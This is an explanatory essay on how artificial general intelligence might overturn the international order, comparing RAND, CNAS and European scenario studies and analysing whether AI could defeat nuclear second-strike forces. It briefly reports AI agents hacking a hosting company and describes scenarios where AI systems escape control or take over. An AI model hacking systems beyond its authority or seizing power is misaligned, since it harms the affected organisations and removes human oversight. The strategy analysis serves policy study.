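# Unlikely but consequential ways that artificial general intelligence could overturn the international order

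## What is the present international order, and what would it mean to overturn it?

The international order is the distribution of power among states and the rules, alliances and deterrents that keep it in place. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. No one has built it, except under the loosest definitions. Analysts of world politics have begun to ask whether AGI would change who holds power, or even whether states would keep it. Most of them think the extreme outcomes are improbable, though some people who build AI systems disagree. The writing on the subject is largely American and focuses on the United States and China, so other governments tend to appear as bystanders, though they do not see themselves that way.

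### Five working parts

The United States and China are more powerful than any other country. Together they produce about two-fifths of world output and pay for about half of world military spending. Their lead in AI is even larger. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 percent. In 2024, American developers produced forty notable AI models, Chinese developers fifteen and European developers three.

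Governments in the European Union, the Gulf, India, Japan and South Korea hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by holding an advantage in some layer of the industry, such as chips, energy, data centres or talent. They also hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it. Segal doubts that this will be enough if frontier models continue to need huge amounts of capital and energy. China's aims are less clear than the word "race" suggests. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide Chinese AI researchers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

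Alliances extend American power over much of the world. The 32 members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and separate treaties cover Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines. China has one formal treaty ally, North Korea. For countries such as Germany and Japan, much of the value of alliance is that the United States promises to defend them with nuclear weapons if it must, and they go without their own. The promise works only while the ally believes it. The United States might care less about keeping it if its government thought the country invulnerable, and might be unable to keep it after falling behind a rival.

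Nuclear deterrence is the part of the present order that most directly prevents war between the great powers. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia own most of the warheads. Deterrence depends less on the number of warheads than on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. Submarines hide at sea and trucks move missiles around the countryside, so an attacker can never be confident of destroying everything, and a handful of surviving warheads would do unbearable damage. This is why a country as poor as North Korea can deter one as strong as the United States. Deterrence therefore rests on the physical difficulty of finding weapons and intercepting missiles, and it would be undermined if an attacker could find every submarine or shoot down nearly every missile fired in reply.

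Treaties and institutions form the written part of the order. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each hold a veto. Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five members renounce nuclear weapons. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization play a similar role in money and trade. No police force enforces these rules, and powerful states break them when the stakes seem high enough. Parts of the written order are also weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. No treaty limits the building of AGI, though the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS,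 told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

The remaining part of the order, so familiar that people rarely list it, is that governments outrank companies and armed groups. Governments tax, license and jail, and they command the armies. AI is already putting some strain on this. The American government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, whereas private investment in AI in the United States passed $109 billion in 2024. Segal argues that firms of this size could set standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from models and data in a dispute over tax. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, had gone further, suggesting that AI itself might become a geopolitical actor with objectives different from those of governments and companies.

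For now, states still rank above companies, though not cleanly. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, fell out with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon punished the company by designating it a supply chain risk, even though the American military was relying on its model, Claude, in operations in Iran.

### Shifts and overturnings

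States constantly gain power relative to one another while the rules of the international order persist. Overturning the order would mean that one state came to dominate all the others, that states lost their primacy, or that deterrence stopped working.

The end of the Cold War shows how far power can shift while the rules carry over. In December 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen countries, and the United States lost its only equal. But Russia took the Soviet seat on the Security Council, and NATO continued. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their soil to Russia and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. Deterrence also held, because Russia kept an arsenal that could destroy the United States.

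The closest modern example of an overturned international order is 1945. The old balance among the European powers and Japan had failed to prevent a world war. Germany and Japan were occupied, Britain and France were too weak to hold their empires for long, and the victors replaced the League of Nations with the United Nations. In August the United States used atomic bombs, which no other country had.

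Even 1945 only partly meets the definition. The Soviet Union did not test an atomic bomb until August 1949, and for those four years the United States had both a nuclear monopoly and by far the largest economy in the world. It still could not dictate to Moscow, which tightened its hold on eastern Europe during that time. The American arsenal was small, the public wanted its soldiers home, and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. States also remained the highest political authority throughout. If AGI fully overturned the international order, the change would go beyond anything in the past century.

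That history bears on a claim that enthusiasts for AGI often take for granted, namely that whoever builds it first will run the world. CNAS rejects it. A state with AGI would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence, which means finding particular valuable tasks that AGI can do, and do more cheaply than the alternatives. Sometimes this conversion might simply fail. The CNAS study names five mechanisms through which AGI could alter the balance between the United States and China:

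- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over what people around the world read and believe
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment, where AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, or outright loss of control
- political effects that follow from all of these

Most of the changes these mechanisms could cause would shift the international order without overturning it. For example, China's economy might grow a few percentage points faster than that of the United States, or the reverse, while the Security Council continued to meet.

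If every country kept its flag and its seat at the United Nations but had to rent its AI from one foreign government, it would be unclear whether the present order had been overturned. A fair test is whether a second-tier power, such as India or France, could still refuse the strongest state something that state considers vital, and survive. Today it could. If it no longer could, one state would dominate in practice, even if other countries remained formally independent.

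### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

There is no generally agreed definition of AGI. One definition requires a system to perform any intellectual task that humans can, so a single persistent weakness disqualifies it. CNAS says the term usually means human-level performance "on a wide variety of tasks", which is a much easier standard to meet. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans in every field.

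An intelligence explosion is a supposed route from the present order to its overthrow. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that if people can build a machine better than themselves at designing machines, that machine can design a better one still. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers need twelve months to build a system that doubles the speed of AI research, and that every later system doubles it again. The next step takes six months, the one after that three, and all the steps after the first fit within one more year. This result depends on each system doubling the speed again. If good ideas become harder to find, or if researchers have to wait for chips and experiments, each gain may be smaller than the last, and the burst of progress then levels off.

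The related term "recursive self-improvement" is looser than "intelligence explosion". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. By that definition, a programmer's coding assistant already counts to some small degree, but that does not imply an intelligence explosion.

By late 2026 AI systems could carry out long stretches of technical work on their own, though not dependably. The best-known gauge is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated chart from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In spring 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, and cautioned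 that readings above sixteen hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR was running out of hard tasks. It had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In November, after a new round of tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Results from everyday work are lower. OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents (systems that work through a task over many steps) succeeded on 46 percent of in-house research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

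These numbers depend on the success rate required. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, set it at 80 percent and calculated from the companies' own data that AI systems manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools. An 80 percent success rate is a strict requirement for work that a colleague can check and send back, but it would be far too low for a system acting without supervision in a military crisis. Task length is also an uneven measure of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A steady rate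 of doubling therefore does not mean steady progress in ability.

Whether current systems are close to AGI depends largely on the definition. The commentator Zvi, reviewing a recent Anthropic model in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, called the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning brilliant at some things and poor at others. By the strict definition, the same generation of systems can still look far from AGI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI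 and judged none of the designs useful. The models did better in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result.

How people define AGI affects what they conclude about world politics. An analyst who defines it as software that can do the work of a capable all-round office worker can reasonably expect AGI to arrive soon and leave the order standing. Another, who defines it as a system that outdoes the best experts at everything one can do on a computer, may expect upheaval, and may also have a later date in mind. Zvi similarly complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasters often name different milestones without noticing. CNAS adds that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, in which case governments could not agree on whether it had happened. For the questions that follow, whether a system counts as AGI often matters less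 than whether it has some specific ability. A system that could track every submarine in the ocean would threaten deterrence even if it could not judge a philosophical argument.

### Six pathways

A pathway is a chain of events that leads from AGI development to a changed international order. Six of them could end in an overturning:

- One state uses AGI to build weapons or defences that cancel the military power of all the others, their nuclear forces included.
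- One state's economy, with AGI doing much of the work, grows so much faster than the rest that other countries can no longer resist its demands.
- A government that expects a rival to reach AGI first goes to war while it still thinks it can win.
- Power passes from governments to a small group of people who control AGI, or to AI systems that nobody can correct or stop.
- AGI becomes so widely available that small groups can do damage no government is able to prevent, and every state weakens at once.
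- Governments halt AGI development, by agreement or by force, and the powers of inspection and punishment that they create for the purpose become a new order in their own right.

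## How do analysts find pathways that trends do not predict?

Most planners extend current trends, describe the future that looks most likely, and write a plan for it. This was sensible during the forty years of the Cold War. But in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a RAND study for the United States Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) argued that this approach works only when the most likely future has at least a roughly even chance of happening. In uncertain times, the most likely of many possible futures may have a much smaller chance, and a plan that depends on it will probably fail.

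A chart of AI progress may suggest that systems will soon manage tasks that take a person weeks, but it can't show whether a rival government would wait patiently while that happened, or whether one bad accident would frighten everyone into a treaty. Analysts have two main ways to find pathways like these. Some take an existing plan and look for whatever would wreck it. Others pick a few large uncertainties, combine their possible outcomes, and describe the world that each combination would produce.

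### Looking for what a plan takes for granted

Dewar and colleagues took the plan as their starting point. Planners do not know the future, but they can find out what they are assuming about it. The method has five steps:

1. **List the important assumptions.** An assumption is a claim about the future that the plan rests on, whether or not anyone wrote it down. It is important if the planners would have to change the plan a great deal were it false.
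2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false before the planning period ends.
3. **Define signposts**, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. **Define shaping actions**, which are attempts to keep an assumption true or, if the planners would welcome the change, to make it fail.
5. **Define hedging actions**, which leave the organisation better prepared if the assumption fails anyway.

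When the researchers applied this to a draft of the Army's future doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One of the 23 was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. By the researchers' definition this assumption was unimportant, because the Army would operate much as before if it turned out false in some war. The whole concept depended on an unstated assumption that American long-range weapons would work against the enemy. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing". He explains the last two steps with the example of a Friday dinner date. If your car is unreliable, taking it to the garage is a shaping action, and asking your neighbour whether you could borrow hers is a hedging action.

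Planners find new pathways in the fifth step. To work out a hedge, they describe a fictional world in which the assumption has already failed, and then explore it. They treat the failure as certain during the exercise, though they have claimed only that it is plausible.

Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell did something similar in the years before 1985. They were considering a huge gas platform in the North Atlantic, which made sense only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal agreement among European governments to buy no more than 35 percent of their oil and gas from the Soviet Union. The planners asked what could end the agreement, decided that a political thaw in Moscow could, and drew up a list of people who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev. This account comes from Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner with a stake in the story's success,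 and scenarios that came to nothing are reported less often. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing can prove a planning method in the short term, so they judge it by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because planners may find a method useful for making them feel prepared.

### Suppose nuclear retaliation stopped being possible

The same steps can be applied to the international order. Every nuclear-armed government assumes in its planning that enough of its weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Allies that rely on American weapons, such as Germany and Japan, make the same assumption about the American arsenal. The assumption is important because a government that stopped believing it would have to rethink the size of its arsenal, the readiness of its missiles and its promises to other countries.

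Analysts can look for these pathways by asking what could break an assumption behind the current order, such as the assumption that a nuclear state could retaliate after a first strike. The answer depends on how far ahead they plan. Hardly anything could break that assumption within two years. Within twenty, AGI might speed up research on sensors that find submarines and mobile missiles, defences that intercept whatever survives the first strike, or cyberattacks that stop a leader's order from reaching the crews. Analysts can study these possibilities without thinking any of them likely.

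If the assumption fails and country A can destroy or block nearly all of country B's weapons, B's generals can no longer plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. They have to be ready to fire at the first warning, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous. They will also want more warheads in more places, and may give junior officers authority to launch. A can see these preparations and has a reason to strike before B completes them.

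If B is the United States, then Germany, Japan and South Korea have to wonder whether the American guarantee would still protect them. They could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and build their own nuclear weapons, or come to terms with A. Britain, France and North Korea would probably lose their nuclear deterrents before the largest powers did, because they have fewer weapons to find.

Much of this would follow even if B merely believed that A had the ability. But A could never rehearse the whole attack, and if it failed the first time, A could lose its own cities. A's leaders might therefore decline to use an advantage that looked overwhelming in theory.

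Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, which is difficult here because a government that had learned to track submarines would keep it secret, and one that had not might hint that it had. Dewar and colleagues also advise an organisation to consider starting on a remedy now if the remedy takes a long time and the warning would come too late or not at all. A new class of missile submarine takes well over a decade to design and build, so two or three years of warning would not help much.

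This exercise started from one assumption and led to two of the six pathways, military dominance and preventive war. It also led to a possibility outside the six, a rush by American allies to acquire nuclear weapons, which AGI could set off even if none of those allies had AGI.

### RAND's eight scenarios

The best-known attempt to cross large uncertainties is also from RAND, and is a follow-up to the 2023 paper. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, then described eight ways the transformation might go. They chose scenarios for the size of their consequences, regardless of probability, reasoning that even a small chance of an extreme loss can call for a response from governments. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote of the failure to foresee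 Pearl Harbor that there is "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

The team first read the academic literature on AI and geopolitics. They found little theory in it, so they also read statements by companies, journalists and technologists. They drafted scenarios and discussed them with 26 people, including AI researchers, writers on geopolitics and former policymakers, in confidential interviews of about an hour. Then they revised the scenarios.

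The result has two axes, the centralisation of AGI development and the geopolitical outcome. Centralisation means whether a single actor leads development or several race closely. Interviewees repeatedly named it as a critical influence on the outcome. Many thought that a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern, and that a world with many would put them in untrustworthy hands. The researchers also liked this axis because American policy can affect it, for example through export controls on chips.

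| | AGI empowers the United States | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several actors race** | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One actor leads** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The Wild Frontier, AGI spreads to almost everyone, and in The AGI Coup, the AI systems themselves take over. In The Corked Bottle, countries agree to a treaty after an accident. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China starts a conflict because it fears falling behind for good. Judged by whether a second-tier power could still refuse the strongest state, the coalition of democracies and the second Cold War look like shifts in the order, while most of the other scenarios could overturn it.

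Pavel and colleagues do not claim that their set of scenarios is complete. They acknowledge that the scenarios depend on assumptions that may prove false, and that the interviewees were mostly experts in AI, who may give too much weight to the technology.

The interviewees saw an earlier set of scenarios, not the final eight. In that set, humanity either governed AGI successfully, by controlling or stopping it, or failed, and AI, one country or alliance, or armed groups prevailed. The interviews therefore shaped the final table but did not test it. They also give little support to its outcome axis. According to Pavel and colleagues, the experts disliked thinking of the result as the United States "winning" or "losing" and expected something more mixed, but two of the table's four columns still record which side gains. The interviewers asked which outcome was most likely, but the published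 study gives only the main themes of the answers, without counts.

The last column is also odd. By definition, it covers cases where development stops before AGI arrives and so has no effect on geopolitics, but its two scenarios are a treaty with international inspectors, which the United States and China both evade, and a conflict between nuclear powers.

The study borrows from assumption-based planning but reverses the method. Dewar starts with an existing plan and negates its assumptions, so every resulting scenario matters to the planner. Pavel and colleagues start with eight future worlds and work out what would have to be true for each. This helps analysts imagine more possibilities and exposes hidden assumptions. The New '90s, for instance, requires China to stay more than a year behind. But none of the eight is based on the failure of nuclear retaliation, which follows from negating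 a single assumption. Mushroom Cloud Computing depends on retaliation remaining possible, since Pavel and colleagues list China's nuclear weapons among the things that might keep it from going to war.

### How other lists compare

A few months earlier, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, also at RAND, listed five problems in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). AGI might produce a wonder weapon, cause a systemic shift in the balance of power, help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction, become an actor with its own agency, and create instability. CNAS sorted the subject by its five mechanisms, from economic growth to loss of control, and then by four phases: both the United States and China pursue AGI, one of them is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. The eight scenarios mostly obscure timing, which matters because a government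 about to fall behind faces a different choice from one that fell behind years ago.

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, resembles the RAND table more closely. Both use centralisation as a variable, but *The future of AI* combines it with speed, meaning whether AI takes over AI research and improves quickly or progress levels off. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, include a plateau, dominance by a few large companies, an arms race and a runaway take-off.

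| Pathway | Pavel and colleagues | Mitre and Predd | CNAS | Centre for Future Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state cancels the others' military power | The New '90s, in part | Wonder weapon | New military capabilities | Arms race, in part |
| One economy outgrows the rest | The New '90s; Authoritarian Advantage | Systemic shift in power | Faster growth | Big AI, in part |
| A government goes to war to avoid falling behind | Mushroom Cloud Computing | Instability | A risk of the race, outside the five mechanisms | Arms race |
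| Power passes from governments to a few people or to AI | The AGI Coup | AI with its own agency | Loss of control | Big AI; Take-off |
| Dangerous abilities spread to everyone | The Wild Frontier | Weapons in the hands of non-experts | Not among the five | Plateau, second ending |
| Governments halt development | The Corked Bottle | Not among the five | Not among the five | Arms race, second ending |

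Military advantage, economic advantage and the loss of control over AI appear in every source. A halt to AI development appears only in the two sets of scenarios, probably because Mitre and Predd and CNAS were listing what AGI would do, and a halt would prevent AGI. Only CNAS has a separate heading for influence over what the world reads and believes. Only the Centre for Future Generations has a scenario in which AI progress stalls, a useful possibility for planners to consider. In that scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026, but OpenAI's agents improved sharply between March and October of that year.

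This overlap does not amount to four independent findings. Three of the four lists come from Washington think tanks or RAND, and the people who make such lists talk to one another. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Jeff Alstott of RAND for his advice, and so do Pavel and colleagues. The Centre also thanks two of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Pavel and colleagues cite, and three researchers from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. A pathway may appear in every list because it is a real danger, or because everyone has read the same few documents.

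### Lists from other capitals

American planners can reasonably ask what AGI would do to the United States, but the answer misleads other governments if they treat it as covering the whole subject. Pavel and colleagues mention a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of everyone else, but fold it into the first two columns, reasoning that one side usually gains more. For most governments, this fifth outcome would matter most.

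A planner in Beijing would probably write a scenario in which a different country starts the war. Mushroom Cloud Computing describes a threat from China, although Pavel and colleagues accept that any power that feared permanent weakness might act the same way. CNAS advises the American government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A Chinese planner who read that advice would have good reason to write a scenario in which the United States attacks a Chinese data centre. The planner would also see American chip controls differently. In RAND's coalition of democracies they help to secure a good outcome, whereas China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 objects to technological monopolies and to exclusive groups that hold other countries back. And if AGI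 is less of a goal for Chinese researchers than for those in Silicon Valley, a Chinese list of scenarios might give less space to who invents it and more to whose factories use it.

Analysts in Brussels have produced their own lists. RAND Europe (2025) and the Centre for Future Generations together examined how soon AGI might arrive, how it could reshape geopolitics and whether Europe is ready. The Centre's earlier scenarios show how the results change when Europeans write them. In RAND's scenario of a coalition of democracies, European regulators help the Americans build a common system. In the Centre's take-off scenario, the European Union loses faith in Washington and moves closer to China, whose freely available models it can use.

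One ending of the arms race has no counterpart in the American lists. In it, China blockades Taiwan and hints at nuclear war unless the United States stops its secret AI work. The two countries agree to a pause that neither trusts, with auditors from the EU and several neutral countries. The Europeans then argue that they cannot inspect what they do not understand, and win permission to build advanced AI themselves, which creates a third bloc. The scenario would appeal to Europeans, but the United States and China jointly oversee Europe's AI supply chains, so Europe would not be much of an equal to either.

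An Indian planner might well put the treaty in The Corked Bottle near the top of a list of dangers. Under that treaty, the two leading powers would go on developing AGI in secret while inspectors visited everyone's data centres, which the planner might see as a way for two states to lock in their lead. Pavel and colleagues compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has never joined and regards as discriminatory because it lets only five states keep nuclear weapons.

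## Could AGI let one state cancel the others' military power?

Of the six pathways, military dominance would overturn the international order most directly. If one state could destroy or block everyone else's forces, including their nuclear weapons, no other government could safely refuse its demands. Writers on AI call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one actor can get its way against all others and keep doing so. AGI would probably make a strong military stronger, but cancelling a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate is much harder. The case that AGI could do it depends on how quickly a state could turn a lead in AI into working weapons.

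### From a lead of months to dominance

The argument has four steps:

1. Developers in one country get a few months ahead of everyone else.
2. Their AI systems take over AI research and set off an intelligence explosion, so the gap in ability widens.
3. The leading state uses its AI to design and build new weapons and defences, or to break into rivals' computers.
4. It uses these, or threatens to, before anyone catches up, and shuts down rival AI programmes so that nobody ever does.

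Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They point out that it also requires the leading state to keep control of its own superintelligence, and many people who accept the other steps doubt that it could.

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the best-known advocate of the view that AGI could let one state cancel the others' military power. His essay *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) opens with the claim that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". If there is a rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough, even against a country with nuclear weapons. He imagines superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every missile a rival could fire. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are a little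 more cautious in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They write that a country with the only superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). The comparison omits that smallpox and many thousands of local allies helped the Spanish.

Aschenbrenner hopes the United States could avoid fighting by offering China and others a deal once its victory was certain. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they accepted limits on the technology. China would probably see this offer as an ultimatum.

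An intelligence explosion widens the leader's advantage in ability but not its lead in time. Suppose, as before, that the first doubling of research speed takes twelve months and each later doubling takes half as long as the last. After 23 months the leader has completed four doublings and does research at sixteen times the original speed. A country six months behind has completed one doubling and works at twice the original speed, but six months later it reaches the speed the leader had at 23 months. The follower doesn't even need to catch up, because it only needs enough ability to keep some of its missiles safe. The leader therefore has a matter of months to design, build and use new weapons, unless it can slow the follower down. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also note the objection that spies could make any lead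 short-lived.

A weapon made of software would leave much less to build. Mitre's testimony to the United States Senate in March 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, includes one among its examples of wonder weapons, which are suddenly available capabilities that give their first owner a decisive edge. An AGI might be so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computers that it made possible "a splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts "splendid first strike", an old nuclear strategy term for an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. Mitre's cyber strike would stop the victim from retaliating with a cyberattack, but the victim would still have its missiles.

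Some accounts assume dominance without arguing for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race mathematically and assumes that the first country with an AGI that obeys it dominates the runner-up in every domain, and that the runner-up has no credible second strike. Setting the loser's payoff close to zero makes the equations easier to solve, but it doesn't explain how the winner would find the loser's submarines.

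### What a disarming strike has to do

An attacker could defeat a second strike by destroying the weapons, blocking the order to fire or intercepting the missiles. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, discussed these three routes in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. The attacker would probably have to combine them, and it would have to move very fast. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) points out that many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing as soon as their sensors detect an attack, before anything has landed.

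Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines make very little. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had noticed the other. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, and underwater drones could follow a submarine once it was found. Pimpale also suggests satellites that use radar to spot a moving submarine's wake, and others that use lasers to detect a submarine within about 200 metres of the surface, though the lasers need clear weather.

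Winter-Levy suggests that a defender could jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. It could also move its submarines somewhere no enemy can follow. James Fearon, a political scientist, repeats a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put theirs in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. His essay, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), is the most thorough recent case against the idea that AGI could cancel nuclear deterrence.

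Missiles on trucks are easier to find. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train an image-recognition system on, and the United States already collects more satellite data than its analysts can read. Crews can hide under nets and bridges, move at night or under cloud, and set out decoys. In a crisis, the defending state could shoot down the satellites, although that might start a war. Missiles in silos stay in one place, but the attacker has to hit them almost directly, and before they launch.

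Killing a state's leaders or cutting their communications may not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union, whose leaders did not trust their officers with the authority to launch, prepared for such an attack with a semi-automatic system called Perimetr. The system, which Austin Long describes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), allowed a launch without further orders from the leadership once someone had switched it on and certain conditions were met. A government that feared an AI-assisted attack on its commanders might build something similar, perhaps with AI in it. That would strengthen deterrence but also make accidents more frightening.

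The attacker must then stop whatever survives. Missile defence must handle decoys and hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs delivered by other means. Fearon mentions smuggling and Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater. The number of targets is also growing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) estimate in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that China has roughly 600 warheads and is on course for about 1,500 by 2035.

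### Why 95 percent is not enough

Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases at least one submarine survives, and Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each.

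Each additional target lowers the attacker's chance of destroying them all. If the rival also has fifty mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying every target falls to about 36 percent. Missile defence helps less than one might expect. If a surviving submarine fires a hundred warheads and the defence has a 95 percent chance of stopping each, an average of five will get through, and the chance of stopping them all is about 0.6 percent.

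The attempts would not be fully independent. A decoy that fooled the attacker's system once might fool it everywhere, so the attacker could sink all ten submarines or miss them all. If the failures were perfectly linked, the chance of sinking all ten would rise to 95 percent, but if the attack failed, the rival would keep its whole fleet.

Whether such odds would tempt anyone depends on the stakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a formula for an ordinary nuclear standoff. Let *V* be what the attacker gains if the strike works, *D* the damage it suffers if the strike fails, *I* the fixed cost of acting, and *p* the probability of success. The attacker breaks even when

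*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* = 0, or *V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

If we ignore *I*, which is small compared with the damage from a nuclear war, an attacker with a 60 percent chance of success has to value victory at two-thirds of the damage that retaliation would do to it. With a 95 percent chance, it has to value victory at only about one-nineteenth of that damage. Deterrence could therefore fail even if the attacker isn't certain of success, because a reckless leader who believed the chance was 95 percent might attack.

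But the 95 percent would be hard to establish, because no one can rehearse the attack. A simulation would depend on guesses about equipment that the enemy keeps secret, and Fearon doubts that even AGI could put a reliable probability on a plan with thousands of uncertain steps. Lalwani asks what an American president would do if advisers told him that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might not believe them, and if he did, he would still have to decide whether to risk the country on it.

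By the same calculation, smaller nuclear powers would probably lose their deterrents first. Britain and France each rely heavily on having at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. If only one were at sea, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying any given submarine would have a 95 percent chance of destroying the whole force at sea. The other submarines would be in port, where they are easy to find. The attacker would still have to consider how Britain's and France's allies would respond.

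### Breaking in instead of blowing up

Cyberattack is the most plausible way for AGI to give an attacker a sudden advantage, because software can be copied quickly and needs no factory. AI systems improved quickly at hacking in 2026. Frederick Kempe, in a column for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites reports that the AI model Claude Mythos can find and exploit thousands of previously unknown flaws in the software behind banks, communications and other infrastructure. He takes this as a sign that the advantage in cyberspace, and perhaps on the battlefield, will go to whoever exploits AI first. AI systems have also used these skills outside exercises. Rendall and colleagues cite the reports that OpenAI and METR published in August 2026 after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

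Testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, also measure this ability by having AI systems attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges. An AI system that takes over such a network has shown that it can carry out a long series of steps without help, from finding a way in to gaining control of other machines. But this is weak evidence about attacks on nuclear forces. Designers make sure that there is a way through each range, and the system usually starts with some connection to its target and can try again after a mistake. In a real attack on a nuclear command system, one mistake might put the missile crews on alert.

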